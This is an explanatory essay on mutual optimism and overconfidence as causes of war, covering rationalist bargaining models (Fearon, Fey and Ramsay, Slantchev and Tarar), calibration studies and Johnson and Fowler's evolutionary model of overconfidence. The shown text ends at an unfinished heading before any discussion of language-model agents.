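# Overconfidence and mutual optimism as causes of fighting, in human wargames and language-model agents

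## What it means for both sides to expect to win

Mutual optimism is one explanation for why opponents fight when they could have settled. Each side rates its own chances of winning so highly that it asks for more than the other will give up, so no settlement can satisfy both. Historians and political scientists developed the idea to explain wars between states. Researchers have since looked for it in games between people, including a 2006 wargame, and in simulated conflicts where language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) choose the moves.

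Mutual optimism is meant to explain why two sides fight when a deal could leave both better off. A war kills people, uses up money and often wrecks part of what the two sides are fighting over. If they could agree beforehand to whatever division the war would have produced, both would avoid those losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats the failure to reach such a deal as the central puzzle, since both governments know in advance that a war will bring losses. Leaders might be irrational and overlook the losses, or they might collect the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon set both answers aside and asked why rational leaders who do take the losses into account might still fight. Many earlier writers had thought it enough that each government expected to come out ahead. He objected that a government can expect to gain from a war and still do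 better out of a deal, so the expectation of gain does not explain why the two sides failed to reach one.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey had already proposed an answer in *The Causes of War*, first published in 1973. He wrote, as quoted by Fearon, that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." Blainey based this on more than two centuries of conflicts. According to a summary by his publisher, Simon & Schuster, he found that the leaders on each side usually expected to defeat the other, though in some wars one side expected to win and its rival expected only to avoid defeat. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) explain why these expectations matter in negotiations. A state can always go to war to enforce its demands, so it will accept no less in talks than it expects to get by fighting. If both sides expect to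 get a great deal by fighting, there may be no agreement that both would accept.

### The bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two people can agree on how to split $100, or they can fight for all of it at a cost of $20 each. If each has an even chance of winning, the fight is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting, and there are many such splits because fighting would waste $40 that they could otherwise share. If each is instead certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much.

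The general case needs only a little algebra. Set the value of the prize at 1. Side A states a probability *p* that it will win, and side B states a probability *q* that B will win. Fighting costs A an amount *c* and B an amount *d*, both as fractions of the prize. If the two sides care only about their average return, A values the fight at *p* − *c* and will refuse any smaller share, while B will refuse anything below *q* − *d*. A deal is possible only if these two minimum demands fit inside the prize. It follows that no deal exists when

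*p* + *q* > 1 + *c* + *d*

that is, when the two probabilities together exceed 1 plus both costs. Otherwise, the settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, given their beliefs and costs, make up the bargaining range. A's share can lie anywhere from *p* − *c* up to 1 − *q* + *d*, so the range has a width of 1 + *c* + *d* − *p* − *q*. If the sides agree about the odds, *p* and *q* add up to exactly 1 and the width is simply *c* + *d*. What the fight would have destroyed is what they have to bargain over.

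If fighting costs each side 0.1 of the prize, they cannot settle when their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 1.2. Suppose A puts its chance at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6, for a sum of 1.3. A wants at least 0.6 of the prize and B wants at least 0.5, so no division satisfies both. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.55, the sum is 1.15. A will then accept 0.5 and B will accept 0.45, which leaves a bargaining range of 0.05. Both pairs are mutually optimistic, since mutual optimism means only that the two estimates add up to more than one, but the second pair can still make peace. Mutual optimism always narrows the bargaining range, but it eliminates the range only when the sum of the estimates exceeds one by more than the combined costs of fighting.

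Both sides can "expect to win" in the sense of the inequality even if one thinks it will probably lose. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, point out that the two estimates need only be inconsistent with each other. For example, estimates of 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B rule out a deal at the same costs. (One of the two must exceed one half, or the sum could not pass 1.) Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 roughly fits this pattern. Russian leaders thought their forces almost certain to beat Japan's, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty, and then only if Japan attacked at once. Those estimates add up to nearly 1.5, so the costs of the war would have had to come to almost half the value of the stakes to leave room for a settlement. But the war was not purely a case of optimism about the odds in battle, because the Russians also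 misjudged Japan's willingness to fight. They refused real concessions over Korea and Manchuria partly because they believed that Japan would not dare to attack.

The costs in the inequality are relative to the stakes. The same number of casualties is a smaller cost in a fight for national survival than in a quarrel over a fishing ground, so a disagreement about the odds that would still allow a deal in a minor dispute can rule one out in a major one. Underestimating the costs of war raises a side's minimum demand, just as overestimating its chance of winning does. Slantchev and Tarar include expected costs, the length of the war and the behaviour of allies among the things Blainey's states disagree about. Below, "mutual optimism" refers only to optimism about the chance of winning.

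Fearon's result assumes that the two sides can divide the prize, or make up for an awkward division with payments or concessions elsewhere. It also assumes that neither side prefers a gamble on the whole prize to a sure share of the same average value. Fearon thought both conditions usually hold in disputes between states. He also insisted that there is only one true probability that A will win, whatever the two sides believe. Take the pair that could not settle, with estimates of 0.7 and 0.6, and suppose that A's real chance was 0.55. Fighting was then worth 0.45 to A and 0.35 to B, and any split that gave A between 0.45 and 0.65 would have served both of them better. They fight because, given their beliefs, no split looks better than fighting to both of them.

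Fearon argued, against Blainey, that wars can start without a disagreement about strength. He showed that A and B can agree exactly on the odds and still fight if A does not know how much B minds the costs. A may demand a little too much in the hope that B will give way, and B may refuse.

### Where conflicting estimates come from

Blainey attributed both sides' expectations of victory largely to national moods and to a "process by which nations evade reality". Fearon remarked that this hardly sounds like an account of rational leaders. But rational leaders can still disagree with the enemy about who is likely to win, because each side may have private information, meaning knowledge relevant to the outcome that the other side lacks. In 1904, for example, Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in Northeast Asia than Russia had about Japan's, and it also knew what a decade of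 reform and training had done for its own army.

Fey and Ramsay give an example with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die and look only at their own, and the higher number wins. Suppose both roll a five. Alice knows that four of Bob's six possible rolls would lose to hers, so she puts her chance of winning at two-thirds. Bob reasons in the same way. Their estimates add up to four-thirds, although both have reasoned correctly from the evidence they have. Fey and Ramsay deny that rational players would fight over such estimates once each sees that the other is willing, but Slantchev and Tarar argue that mutual optimism can lead rational opponents to war.

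Alice and Bob held the same beliefs about the dice before they rolled. This is a common prior, the assumption that players would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Fearon took the assumption from the game theorist John Harsanyi. It implies that Alice and Bob will stop disagreeing if they show each other their dice. Two general staffs could in principle do the same by opening their files, although each has good reasons to keep its war plans secret and to exaggerate its strength. Without a common prior, the staffs might still disagree after reading every page, because one believes that modern weapons favour the attacker and the other believes that they favour the defender. Fearon accepted that this is entirely plausible, but he classed it as bounded rationality, a limit on how well people cope with a complicated world.

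### Overconfidence, mutual optimism and aggression

Overconfidence, unlike mutual optimism, is an error in one side's belief. A side is overconfident when it states a chance of success, or ranks itself, higher than the facts warrant. Alice's two-thirds was not overconfident, because it was the right answer for someone who could see only one five. Overconfidence can also occur without mutual optimism. Suppose A's true chance is 0.4 and A puts it at 0.55, while B's true chance is 0.6 and B puts it at 0.4. A is overconfident, yet the estimates add up to 0.95 and the two can settle easily. For the sum to pass 1, at least one estimate has to be higher than the true chance. Friedman (2025) makes this point about mutual optimism in war in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. But an estimate made without bias can still turn out too high on one occasion, as Alice's did.

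A single outcome is weak evidence of whether anyone was overconfident. Friedman gives the example of a general who thinks he has a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses. He may have misjudged his chances, or he may have had bad luck. The usual remedy is to collect many such judgments and check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Well-calibrated generals win about 70 percent of the battles to which they give a 70 percent chance. Friedman could not collect enough battles, so he asked nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance, it was true only 57 percent of the time.

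That error is large, but the bargaining argument depends on a slightly different one, in which both sides are too optimistic about winning. Friedman uses "overconfidence" to mean too much certainty in either direction. For example, statements that the officials rated at 10 percent turned out to be true 32 percent of the time. A commander who made that mistake about his own prospects would be too pessimistic and too ready to settle. Another part of the survey comes closer to measuring mutual optimism. Friedman asked some officials a question and others its opposite, such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram or the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should have added up to 100 percent, but they added up to 110. If two opponents were mistaken by that much about a war, the excess of 0.1 would shrink the bargaining range, but would close it only if their combined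 costs were below a tenth of the prize. The officials were answering quickly and had no side in the matter, so the figure reflects a general readiness to believe whatever statement they are given, rather than how leaders rate their own armies.

Winning also depends on the opponent, so it matters whether people overplace themselves, meaning that they rank themselves too high relative to others. A student who thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her has overplaced herself. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes overplacement from overestimation, as when a student thinks he got five quiz questions right and got three, and from overprecision, which is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Moore and Healy found that overestimation and overplacement tend to occur on different tasks. On hard tasks people overestimate their own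 scores but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but believe they did better. Moore and Healy argue that this happens because people know little about their own performance and even less about anyone else's, so their guesses about others stay closer to what they expected beforehand.

It is therefore not safe to assume that contestants are optimistic. Moore and Healy cite an experiment in which the average student estimated a 6 percent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Two such students' estimates would add up to about 12 percent, far below 100, and either student would gladly accept a small share of the prize to avoid the quiz. Likewise, a general who overrates his own troops may overrate the enemy's even more, and he will then sue for peace too early.

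Aggression is a disposition to attack more than the agent's own beliefs and stated payoffs justify. Psychologists disagree about whether overconfidence is also a lasting trait. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found mixed evidence of consistency within the same person, while *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, a joint study by two research teams, found that people's confidence was strongly related across tasks whose results appeared random. Even if overconfidence is a trait, it is a habit of belief rather than a disposition to attack, and someone who habitually overrates their chances may have no wish to fight.

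In the $100 game, suppose A and B both know that A's chance of winning is one half. B offers A $45. The fight is worth only $30 to A, but A attacks anyway, and does so in game after game. Neither side is overconfident, and their estimates add up to 1. Fearon's argument leaves out such agents because he assumes that states do not enjoy fighting for its own sake. If A did enjoy it, its cost of fighting could be negative, and if that cost were negative enough, there would be no deal even between two sides with perfectly accurate beliefs. Someone who saw only the refusal of $45 could not tell this A from a peaceable one that put its chances at 70 percent, since the peaceable A would expect $50 from the fight and would also refuse.

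## Whether rational opponents can fight because both are optimistic

In their 2007 article, Fey and Ramsay argue that mutual optimism cannot explain a war between rational opponents. When Alice and Bob each rolled a five and liked their chances, neither had yet asked why the other was willing to play. Fey and Ramsay argue that rational players would ask, and that the answer would stop them from playing. They think the same holds for governments. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this conclusion assumes either side can have peace whenever it wants, on terms the other has to accept, and that no real government could rely on that.

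### Why a willing opponent is bad news

Suppose Alice and Bob each roll a die, look only at their own roll and decide whether to play. If both agree, the player with the higher number gains 1 point and the other loses 1 point, while a tie is worth nothing. Whatever the result, both also lose a small fee of less than a sixth of a point. If either declines, neither gains or loses anything. If Alice considers only her own roll, she will play with a four, five or six. With a four, for example, she beats three of Bob's possible rolls and loses to two, so she expects to gain a sixth of a point before the fee. If Bob reasons the same way, they will play a quarter of the time.

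Now suppose that Alice also thinks about Bob's decision. Bob will not play with a three or less, so if he agrees to play, he must have at least a four. Alice should then decline with a four, because she can at best tie. Bob can reason the same way, so anyone who agrees to play must have a five or a six. A five can then only tie or lose, so they decline with a five too. That leaves a six, but two players with sixes would pay the fee and tie. They therefore never play, whatever they roll.

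Economists had already proved, in similar "no-trade" theorems about markets, that two people cannot both know that each expects to gain from the same bet. Fey and Ramsay extend the idea to any conflict that meets three conditions. First, both sides know that war is inefficient, so they would have more to share if they settled. Second, war happens only if both prefer it, because either can choose to settle instead. Third, war is self-evident on its eve, which means that when the two sides are about to fight, each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Fey and Ramsay also assume that the opponents share a common prior and draw every conclusion their information allows. The private information can be about almost anything, including troop quality, the costs of fighting and what a settlement would bring.

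The proof starts by supposing that the two sides do fight in some situations, and collects all of those situations together. In each of them, A has some private information and, given that information, expects at least as much from fighting as from settling. If that is true in every one of these situations, it is also true on average across them. The same goes for B. Let *P* be A's average chance of winning across these situations, *S* its average share in a settlement, and *c* and *d* the average costs to A and B. Then

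*P* − *c* ≥ *S*, and (1 − *P*) − *d* ≥ 1 − *S*

Adding the two inequalities gives 1 − *c* − *d* ≥ 1, which cannot be true if *c* + *d* is positive. So no such situation exists, and the two sides never fight.

The third condition matters because it makes both sides average over the same situations. If A could be at war without B knowing it, their averages would cover different cases and would not have to be consistent. The proof allows two private estimates to add up to more than 1 on a particular occasion, as they did when both players had fives. It rules out their sum exceeding 1 by enough to cover the costs in every case where the two sides fight.

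Fey and Ramsay chose these conditions so that war could have no cause other than mutual optimism, and did not claim that real crises meet them. If one side could start a war by itself, for instance, a war would not show that both sides were optimistic. In a later reply, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) describe the original setting as a "thought experiment". If mutual optimism ever causes war, it should do so in this setting, but they found that war does not occur there.

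### Gambling on a low offer

Slantchev and Tarar object to the second condition because letting either side choose the settlement allows one side to impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In their example, two states each have an even chance of winning and war would cost each a quarter of the prize, so fighting is worth 0.25 to both. The available settlement gives one state 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second state would do better by fighting, but the first can impose the settlement by choosing it. Both know the odds exactly, so the peace does not depend on their beliefs about who would win. Slantchev and Tarar accept that the condition makes sense for bets, since anyone can decline a bet and keep their money. But a government that declines to fight cannot stop the other side from attacking. To avoid war, it has to offer the other side at least as much as that side expects to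 get from fighting.

They therefore use a model in which one state must make an offer to avoid war without knowing how much its opponent will accept. Suppose that A wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and that each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A knows whether it is strong, but B does not. B makes one offer, and if A refuses it, they fight. A strong A expects to get 0.7 from a war, so it will refuse anything less. A weak A expects only 0.3. B might sensibly offer either 0.7, which both types would accept, or 0.3, which only a weak A would accept.

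| Share that B offers A | What B gets if A is weak | What B gets if A is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1, after a war |

The high offer always brings peace, but B gives away more than it needs to if A is weak. If B thinks A is weak with probability *w*, the low offer gives B an average of 0.7*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*), or 0.1 + 0.6*w*. This is better than the guaranteed 0.3 from the high offer whenever *w* is more than one third. B will then make the low offer, and if A is strong, A will refuse and fight.

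B can take this gamble even if it thinks that A is probably strong. Suppose it puts the chance that A is weak at 0.4. It then rates its own chance of winning a war at only 0.36 (0.6 against a weak A and 0.2 against a strong one). It still makes the low offer, which is worth 0.34 to it on average, because the high offer is worth only 0.3. If A is strong, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, and the two estimates add up to 1.16, which is below the no-deal threshold of 1.2. Both sides would therefore prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.7 and 0.74 to fighting. B would give A 0.7 if the alternative were certain war, but it risks war because there is a 0.4 chance that A will accept much less.

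The no-deal inequality therefore does not cover every case where two sides might fight. In this example, the estimates add up to more than 1.2 only if B puts the chance that A is weak above one half. Anyone who used that threshold to identify mutual optimism would miss the wars that start when B puts this chance between one third and one half.

Slantchev and Tarar call this the risk-return trade-off. It is a standard model of how wars start, and they argued that it is also a model of mutual optimism. In their account, B is optimistic when it thinks A is likely enough to be weak that a low offer is worth the risk, and A is optimistic when it is strong. They fight only when both are optimistic, because a pessimistic B makes the high offer, which A accepts, and a weak A accepts whatever B offers.

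### Changing one's mind before the war starts

Fey and Ramsay anticipated this kind of example. When A refuses the low offer, B learns that A is strong. B's estimate of its own chances falls from 0.36 to 0.2, and the two sides' estimates now add up to exactly 1. B would rather raise its offer to 0.7 and keep 0.3 than fight for 0.1, but the model allows only one offer. Fey and Ramsay argue that two governments with a "hot line" would communicate again, and that a war that happens only because B cannot do so is not caused by mutual optimism.

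The first of Slantchev and Tarar's two answers is that B cannot always learn A's exact strength from one refusal. They add a third possibility, so that A's chance of winning may be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, with costs still at 0.1 each. Suppose that B puts the probability of the middle case at one third and that of the strongest at 0.3. B's best first offer is the lowest, which only the weakest A accepts. If A refuses, B knows that A is not the weakest but still thinks the middle case slightly more likely than the strongest. Given one more chance, B would make the middle offer and risk war again. With enough further offers B would learn how strong A is, so this answer shows that optimism can outlast a refusal, but not that it would outlast a long negotiation.

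The second answer concerns the hot line itself. Slantchev and Tarar let B make a new offer after every refusal, for as long as it likes, and allow war only if B decides to stop. They also suppose that B already holds more of the prize than it could expect to keep after a war. B can then keep what it has by making unacceptable offers forever, and A, which would rather fight, never gets the chance. Slantchev and Tarar call this result "substantively silly", and they use it to argue that an offer is meaningful only if refusing it can lead to war. They seem right that B should not be able to postpone a war indefinitely. But a model could let B make several offers without letting it make them forever, and governments usually have time for more than one.

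Slantchev and Tarar also doubt that an opponent's willingness to fight is such clear evidence of its strength. Only someone who expects to win has a reason to offer a bet, so the offer is informative. In a crisis, a weak state may also signal that it is willing to fight, hoping the other side will offer it a better deal. A strong state therefore has to do something that a weak one would be afraid to copy, such as mobilising its army, and that can itself lead to war. They count this costly signalling as another way mutual optimism leads to fighting, because each side is trying to correct what it sees as the other's excessive confidence.

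In the *Online Appendix for "Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War"*, Slantchev and Tarar (2010) show that a small change to Fey and Ramsay's own setting makes war possible again. In the original setting, the settlement is the same whichever side asks for it. B gains nothing by standing firm against an opponent that would have settled anyway, so it settles at once, whatever it believes about A. But if B gets an extra 0.05 of the prize when it stands firm and A gives way, and a war would leave B 0.2 worse off than settling, B will stand firm whenever it thinks the chance that A would fight is less than one in five. If A does fight, there is a war, even though either side could have prevented it.

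Fey and Ramsay deliberately left such rewards out, because a large enough reward for standing firm can cause a war that has nothing to do with optimism. If the side that stands firm takes the whole prize when the other gives way, both will stand firm and fight even when they know the exact odds. This is a fair reason to exclude large rewards, but it doesn't apply to the small one in the appendix. There, B stands firm because it is uncertain whether A would fight, and the war disappears when B knows.

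### Optimism on both sides

Fey and Ramsay returned to the bargaining model in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (2016), where they argue that only one side in Slantchev and Tarar's example can be optimistic. A strong A knows that it will win with probability 0.8, and it is hard to call A optimistic for knowing the true odds. They argue that mutual optimism needs private information on both sides. They also object that Slantchev and Tarar count B as optimistic at exactly the point where it begins to gamble, which makes it true by definition that the two sides fight only when both are optimistic.

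The strong-or-weak example shows that the answer depends heavily on the definition of optimism. The table gives three beliefs B might hold when A is in fact strong.

| B's belief that A is weak | Sum of the two estimates | Is a deal possible? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.08 | Yes | Peace |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | Yes | War |
| 0.6 | 1.24 | No | War |

Everyone agrees on what happens in each row, but definitions of mutual optimism differ. If it means that the estimates add up to more than 1, it is present in all three rows, but only two end in war. If it means that no deal is possible, it is present only in the last row, even though the second also ends in war. Under Slantchev and Tarar's definition, it is present in exactly the two rows that end in war, but only because they set the threshold at one third.

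Fey and Ramsay also point out that, once B is willing to gamble, war becomes less likely as B becomes more optimistic. If B's beliefs are right on average, the chance of war is the chance that A is strong, which falls from nearly two-thirds when B is barely willing to gamble to one-tenth when B is 90 percent sure that A is weak. This counts less against the optimism explanation than it seems to, because a confident B still fights every strong A it meets and fights less often only because it meets fewer of them. And if B is overconfident, war can remain likely. If B is 90 percent sure that A is weak but A is actually strong six times out of ten, B will fight six times out of ten.

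Their stronger argument applies when both sides have private information. Suppose each state is equally likely to be strong or weak. Two states of the same kind have even chances, and a strong state beats a weak one with probability 0.8. A state that knows only its own strength puts its chance of winning at 0.65 if it is strong and 0.35 if it is weak. Two strong states are mutually optimistic, since their estimates add up to 1.3, while the estimates of a strong state and a weak one add up to 1. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, Fey and Ramsay's result implies that a strong state will refuse every offer, even one from a weak opponent. The weak state could secure peace with a strong opponent by keeping no more than 0.25 for itself. But it does better on average, getting about 0.35, by asking for a little over half in the hope that the other side is weak too. So a strong state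 and a weak one fight even though their estimates are consistent.

In another example, each state's strength can be anything from 0 to 1, and its chance of winning ranges from one quarter to three quarters. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. In only about 2 percent of pairings are the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning so high that no deal is possible, yet in Fey and Ramsay's solution roughly three-quarters of pairings end in war. Some pairings also settle even though their estimates add up to slightly more than 1, such as when a very strong state makes an offer to a very weak one. Fey and Ramsay prove that, under quite general assumptions about the two sides' strength, mutual optimism so great that no deal is possible is never both necessary and sufficient for war.

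On this account, the fighting results from the offers themselves. A strong state can show its strength by demanding more than a weaker state would dare to. A slightly weaker state then has a reason to demand nearly as much, and demands rise until even opponents with modest hopes refuse them. The states that fight are therefore relatively strong, but their prospects may be poor in absolute terms. In an extreme case, war remains possible even if the side making the offer would rather give up the whole prize than fight, as long as a few of its possible opponents would gain something by fighting.

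In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, Fey and Ramsay (2019) also consider crises in which either side can start a war and peace gives each side half the prize. They imagine a new weapon such as poison gas. A state may be able to attack with gas, defend against it, or do neither. A state with gas wins with probability 0.9 against one with no protection but only 0.3 against one with masks, and all other contests are even. If the three kinds of state are equally common, those with gas and those with masks both put their chances of winning at about 0.57. If the costs of war are low enough, both would seem better off fighting than accepting half the prize.

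But when two states with masks meet, they do not fight, even though both were optimistic beforehand. Each was optimistic mainly because its opponent might have gas, and it could defeat an opponent with gas. Such an opponent would attack anyway, so a state's own decision makes a difference only if the opponent holds back. An opponent that holds back does not have gas, so the chances are even, and even chances do not make war worthwhile. States with gas do attack states with no protection, which expect to lose, so war can also occur without mutual optimism.

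The same reasoning can also make states fight when none of them expects to gain from it. In Fey and Ramsay's other example, two of the three kinds of state win with probability 0.65 against the third, and all other contests are even. The better-armed states put their chances at 0.55 and the vulnerable ones at 0.4. If war costs each side 0.1, nobody expects fighting to be worth more than the half that peace would bring. There is an equilibrium in which they all stay at peace. But there is another in which every better-armed state attacks, because it expects every other better-armed state to attack as well. Its decision then matters only against a vulnerable opponent, where it expects 0.65 less the cost. War breaks out in eight out of nine pairings. (When two better-armed states meet, their estimates do add up to 1.1, so they are mutually optimistic in the sense of the sum, but a deal is still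 possible.)

Fey and Ramsay study the case in which either side can start a war. They prove that if at least one side could have private information that makes war look better than the settlement, there is some risk of war in every equilibrium in which the two sides do not choose at random. If neither side could have such information, a peaceful equilibrium exists. They also prove that any equilibrium with wars includes some wars in which the two sides are not both optimistic. They compare the problem to a building where two students share each office and either can switch on the light. Lit offices with only one student in them show that one student is enough, though someone who sees two students in a lit office might think it takes both.

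This is good evidence against the claim that war requires mutual optimism. But mutual optimism could still cause wars without being necessary or sufficient for them, just as ice on the road causes car crashes. In 2016, Fey and Ramsay called mutual optimism "at best a partial explanation for war", which is milder than their 2007 conclusion that it is not a coherent explanation for war between rational opponents.

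The two pairs of authors disagree partly about words. They use different thresholds for optimism, and they disagree about whether someone who knows the true odds can be called optimistic and whether to call the gamble on a low offer an alternative to mutual optimism or the means by which it works. In their appendix, Slantchev and Tarar nevertheless deny that the dispute is about semantics and call it "a fundamental disagreement about the essence of crisis bargaining". They have a point, because the 2007 theorem applies if a state can have peace merely by choosing it, but rational opponents can fight if a state has to make an offer that the other side might refuse. Fey and Ramsay's later papers mostly model the second kind of conflict and find plenty of wars in it. In substance, the two pairs still disagree about whether optimism on both sides causes those wars or private information is enough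 by itself.

### How optimism can survive

The argument about the dice depends on Alice inferring something about Bob's roll from his willingness to play. If she doesn't, she will play with any roll above three, and if Bob doesn't either, they will sometimes play. Economists have studied this mistake in auctions, where a winning bidder may forget that everyone else thought the object was worth less. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) applies a version of it to war. Its players know how often they will face each kind of opponent and their average chance of winning, but they fail to connect an opponent's strength with what they would gain by defeating it.

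In the paper's main example, each of two players is equally likely to have resources of *R* or nothing. The winner of a war takes everything that both had, less the cost of the war, and the loser gets nothing. Suppose that *R* is 100, the cost is 5, and a rich player beats a poor one with probability 0.9 and another rich one with probability 0.5. For a rich player, war against a rich opponent offers a 50 percent chance of winning 195, while war against a poor one offers a 90 percent chance of winning 95. War is therefore worth 91.5 on average, and a player who reasons correctly will stay at peace and keep 100. A player who overlooks that the larger prize comes with the lower chance of winning will multiply the average chance, 0.7, by the average prize, 145. War then seems to be worth 101.5, so this player prefers to fight.

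The paper proves that this mistake always raises the return a player expects from war, as long as stronger opponents are harder to beat and more rewarding to defeat. A player who only partly overlooks the connection is still too optimistic, and increasingly so the more it overlooks. This optimism is broader than overestimating one's chances. The careful player and the careless one both put their chance of winning at 0.7, but the careless one expects more from a war. A researcher who asked only for their win probabilities would find no difference between them, even though only the careless one would fight.

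Fey and Ramsay show that their 2007 theorem still rules out war if leaders ignore bad news or fail to draw conclusions from silence. For example, a general may learn from his spies when an enemy division has arrived, but fail to infer from their silence that it has not. The theorem fails if leaders rule out the truth, or if they muddle their evidence in certain other ways. In one of Fey and Ramsay's examples, two countries might fight in any of three situations, and the first country would win in only one of them. When it is in a losing situation, it thinks it might be in the winning one and puts its chance of winning at 60 percent. It should have concluded that it would lose, because it would have known if it were in the winning situation. The other country does not know which of the three situations it is in, and correctly puts its own chance of winning at four-sevenths. The two estimates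 add up to about 1.17, so the countries can fight if the costs of war are low enough.

Fey and Ramsay also prove that a game between such muddled players is equivalent to a game between rational players who do not share a common prior. The two general staffs who disagreed about modern weapons are an example. Each already knows that the other holds a different view, so it learns nothing about the enemy's strength from the enemy's willingness to fight, and does not change its mind. The theorem is therefore least able to rule out fighting caused by optimism that comes from something other than private information, although such optimism may for that reason not be fully rational.

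Debs (2022), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, offers a different account, in which states of unequal power can both see a path to victory. There is usually more than one way to win a war. A large army might count on outlasting a small one, while the small one plans to seize the capital before the large one can mobilise. Even if both sides know how many troops the other has, they can still disagree about which of these wars they will fight. The small side also cannot prove that its plan will work without revealing it. This makes mutual optimism between unequal opponents easier to imagine, but secret plans are still private information, so they are not enough by themselves to get around the 2007 theorem. If either side could get a settlement just by asking for one, the large state would wonder why the small one was so willing to fight.

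### Secret alliances as a historical test

This is hard to test on real wars because researchers rarely know what private information each government had. Bas and Schub (2016), in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict*, used secret alliances to get around this problem. A government with a secret ally expects help in a war, but its opponent does not know about the treaty and may overrate its own chances. If both governments have secret allies, both may be too optimistic. Because the treaties often became public later, researchers can work out which governments had information that others lacked. Bas and Schub concluded that mutual optimism contributes to conflict.

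A secret treaty records what a government had reason to believe, which makes it better evidence than leaders' public boasts. But it does not show what chance of winning either government had in mind, or whether the opponent's spies had already found out. A government that expects a war also has good reason to look for a secret ally, so a quarrel may produce both the alliance and the fighting. Even if the alliances themselves made war more likely, this would not settle Slantchev and Tarar's dispute with Fey and Ramsay, since both sides expect private information to lead to war. Testing one view against the other would require comparing how often war broke out between states that both had secret allies and between states where only one did.

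## Models in which overconfident players compete

Fey and Ramsay and their critics mostly studied players with unbiased beliefs, who fight because each knows something the other does not. Players who tend to overrate themselves can be expected to fight more, and they may keep getting into fights that they lose. Their overconfidence could still persist, because in several formal models overconfident players do better than accurate ones, mainly by claiming prizes that more cautious opponents give up.

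### Claiming a prize

Johnson and Fowler (2011), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, imagine two players who come across something that both want, such as food or territory. Each decides whether to claim it without knowing what the other will do. If only one claims the prize, that player takes it for nothing. If both do, they fight, which costs each of them *c*, and the stronger player gets the prize, worth *r*. If neither does, neither gets anything. A player's average payoff is therefore

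*W*(*r* − *c*) − *Lc* + *Or*

where *W* is the chance that it fights and wins, *L* is the chance that it fights and loses, and *O* is the chance that it takes the prize unopposed.

A player claims the prize whenever it thinks it is stronger than its opponent. But it misjudges the opponent's strength by a fixed amount, too high half the time and too low the other half. An overconfident player also adds a constant to its own strength. Opponents cannot see this bias, so it does not deter them. Without the misjudgements nobody would fight, because the weaker player would always give way. Fights happen only when both players think they are stronger, so every fight in this model is a case of mutual optimism.

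Suppose the prize is worth 2, a fight costs each player 1, and players misjudge each other by 1 unit of strength. Differences in strength follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An unbiased player who is stronger by half a unit will overrate its opponent half the time and walk away. An overconfident player who adds 1 to its own strength cancels this error and always claims a prize it could win. But when it underrates its opponent, it also challenges players up to 2 units stronger than itself.

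When two such overconfident players meet, each has a 23.9 percent chance of winning a fight, the same chance of losing one, and a 26.1 percent chance of taking the prize unopposed. Each player's average payoff is 0.239 × 1 − 0.239 × 1 + 0.261 × 2, or about 0.52. The same method gives the payoffs for the other pairings.

| | Payoff against an unbiased opponent | Payoff against an overconfident opponent |
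|---|---|---|
| Unbiased player | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident player | 0.85 | 0.52 |

An overconfident player does better than an unbiased one against both overconfident and unbiased opponents. Johnson and Fowler assume that types with higher payoffs become more common, through breeding or imitation, so overconfidence spreads. But everyone ends up worse off than if they had all stayed unbiased, because fights break out in 48 percent of meetings instead of 17 percent.

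In Johnson and Fowler's model, whether overconfidence is favoured depends on how much the prize is worth relative to the damage from a fight. An overconfident population is the only stable one when the prize is worth more than 1.5 times the damage, and an underconfident population is stable when the prize is worth less than a third of it. Between these thresholds, overconfident and underconfident players can coexist, with two-thirds of them overconfident if the prize and the damage are equal. An unbiased population can also last in this range, but only if the misjudgements are small.

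These thresholds apply when every misjudgement is the same size. Johnson and Fowler also ran simulations in which the errors followed a bell curve, and there overconfidence prevailed whenever the prize was worth more than about 0.7 times the cost of a fight. At 0.8, for example, even the winner of a fight loses more than it gains, but overconfidence can still be an advantage because opponents often back down.

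The model's players decide whether to claim a prize without considering its value or the harm a fight would do them. A player who did consider these might claim a very valuable prize even if it thought it was probably the weaker one. Overconfidence compensates for this omission when the stakes are high, as underconfidence does when they are low. Overconfident players can therefore beat players who have accurate beliefs but follow the same crude rule, though a player with accurate beliefs and a better rule might do just as well. Johnson and Fowler answer that a simple bias may have evolved more easily than the calculation it replaces.

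The players also cannot bargain. If they could split the prize, each would get 1, more than any pairing in the table gives them. Fearon's question of why they do not settle therefore remains open.

### Overconfident states on a map

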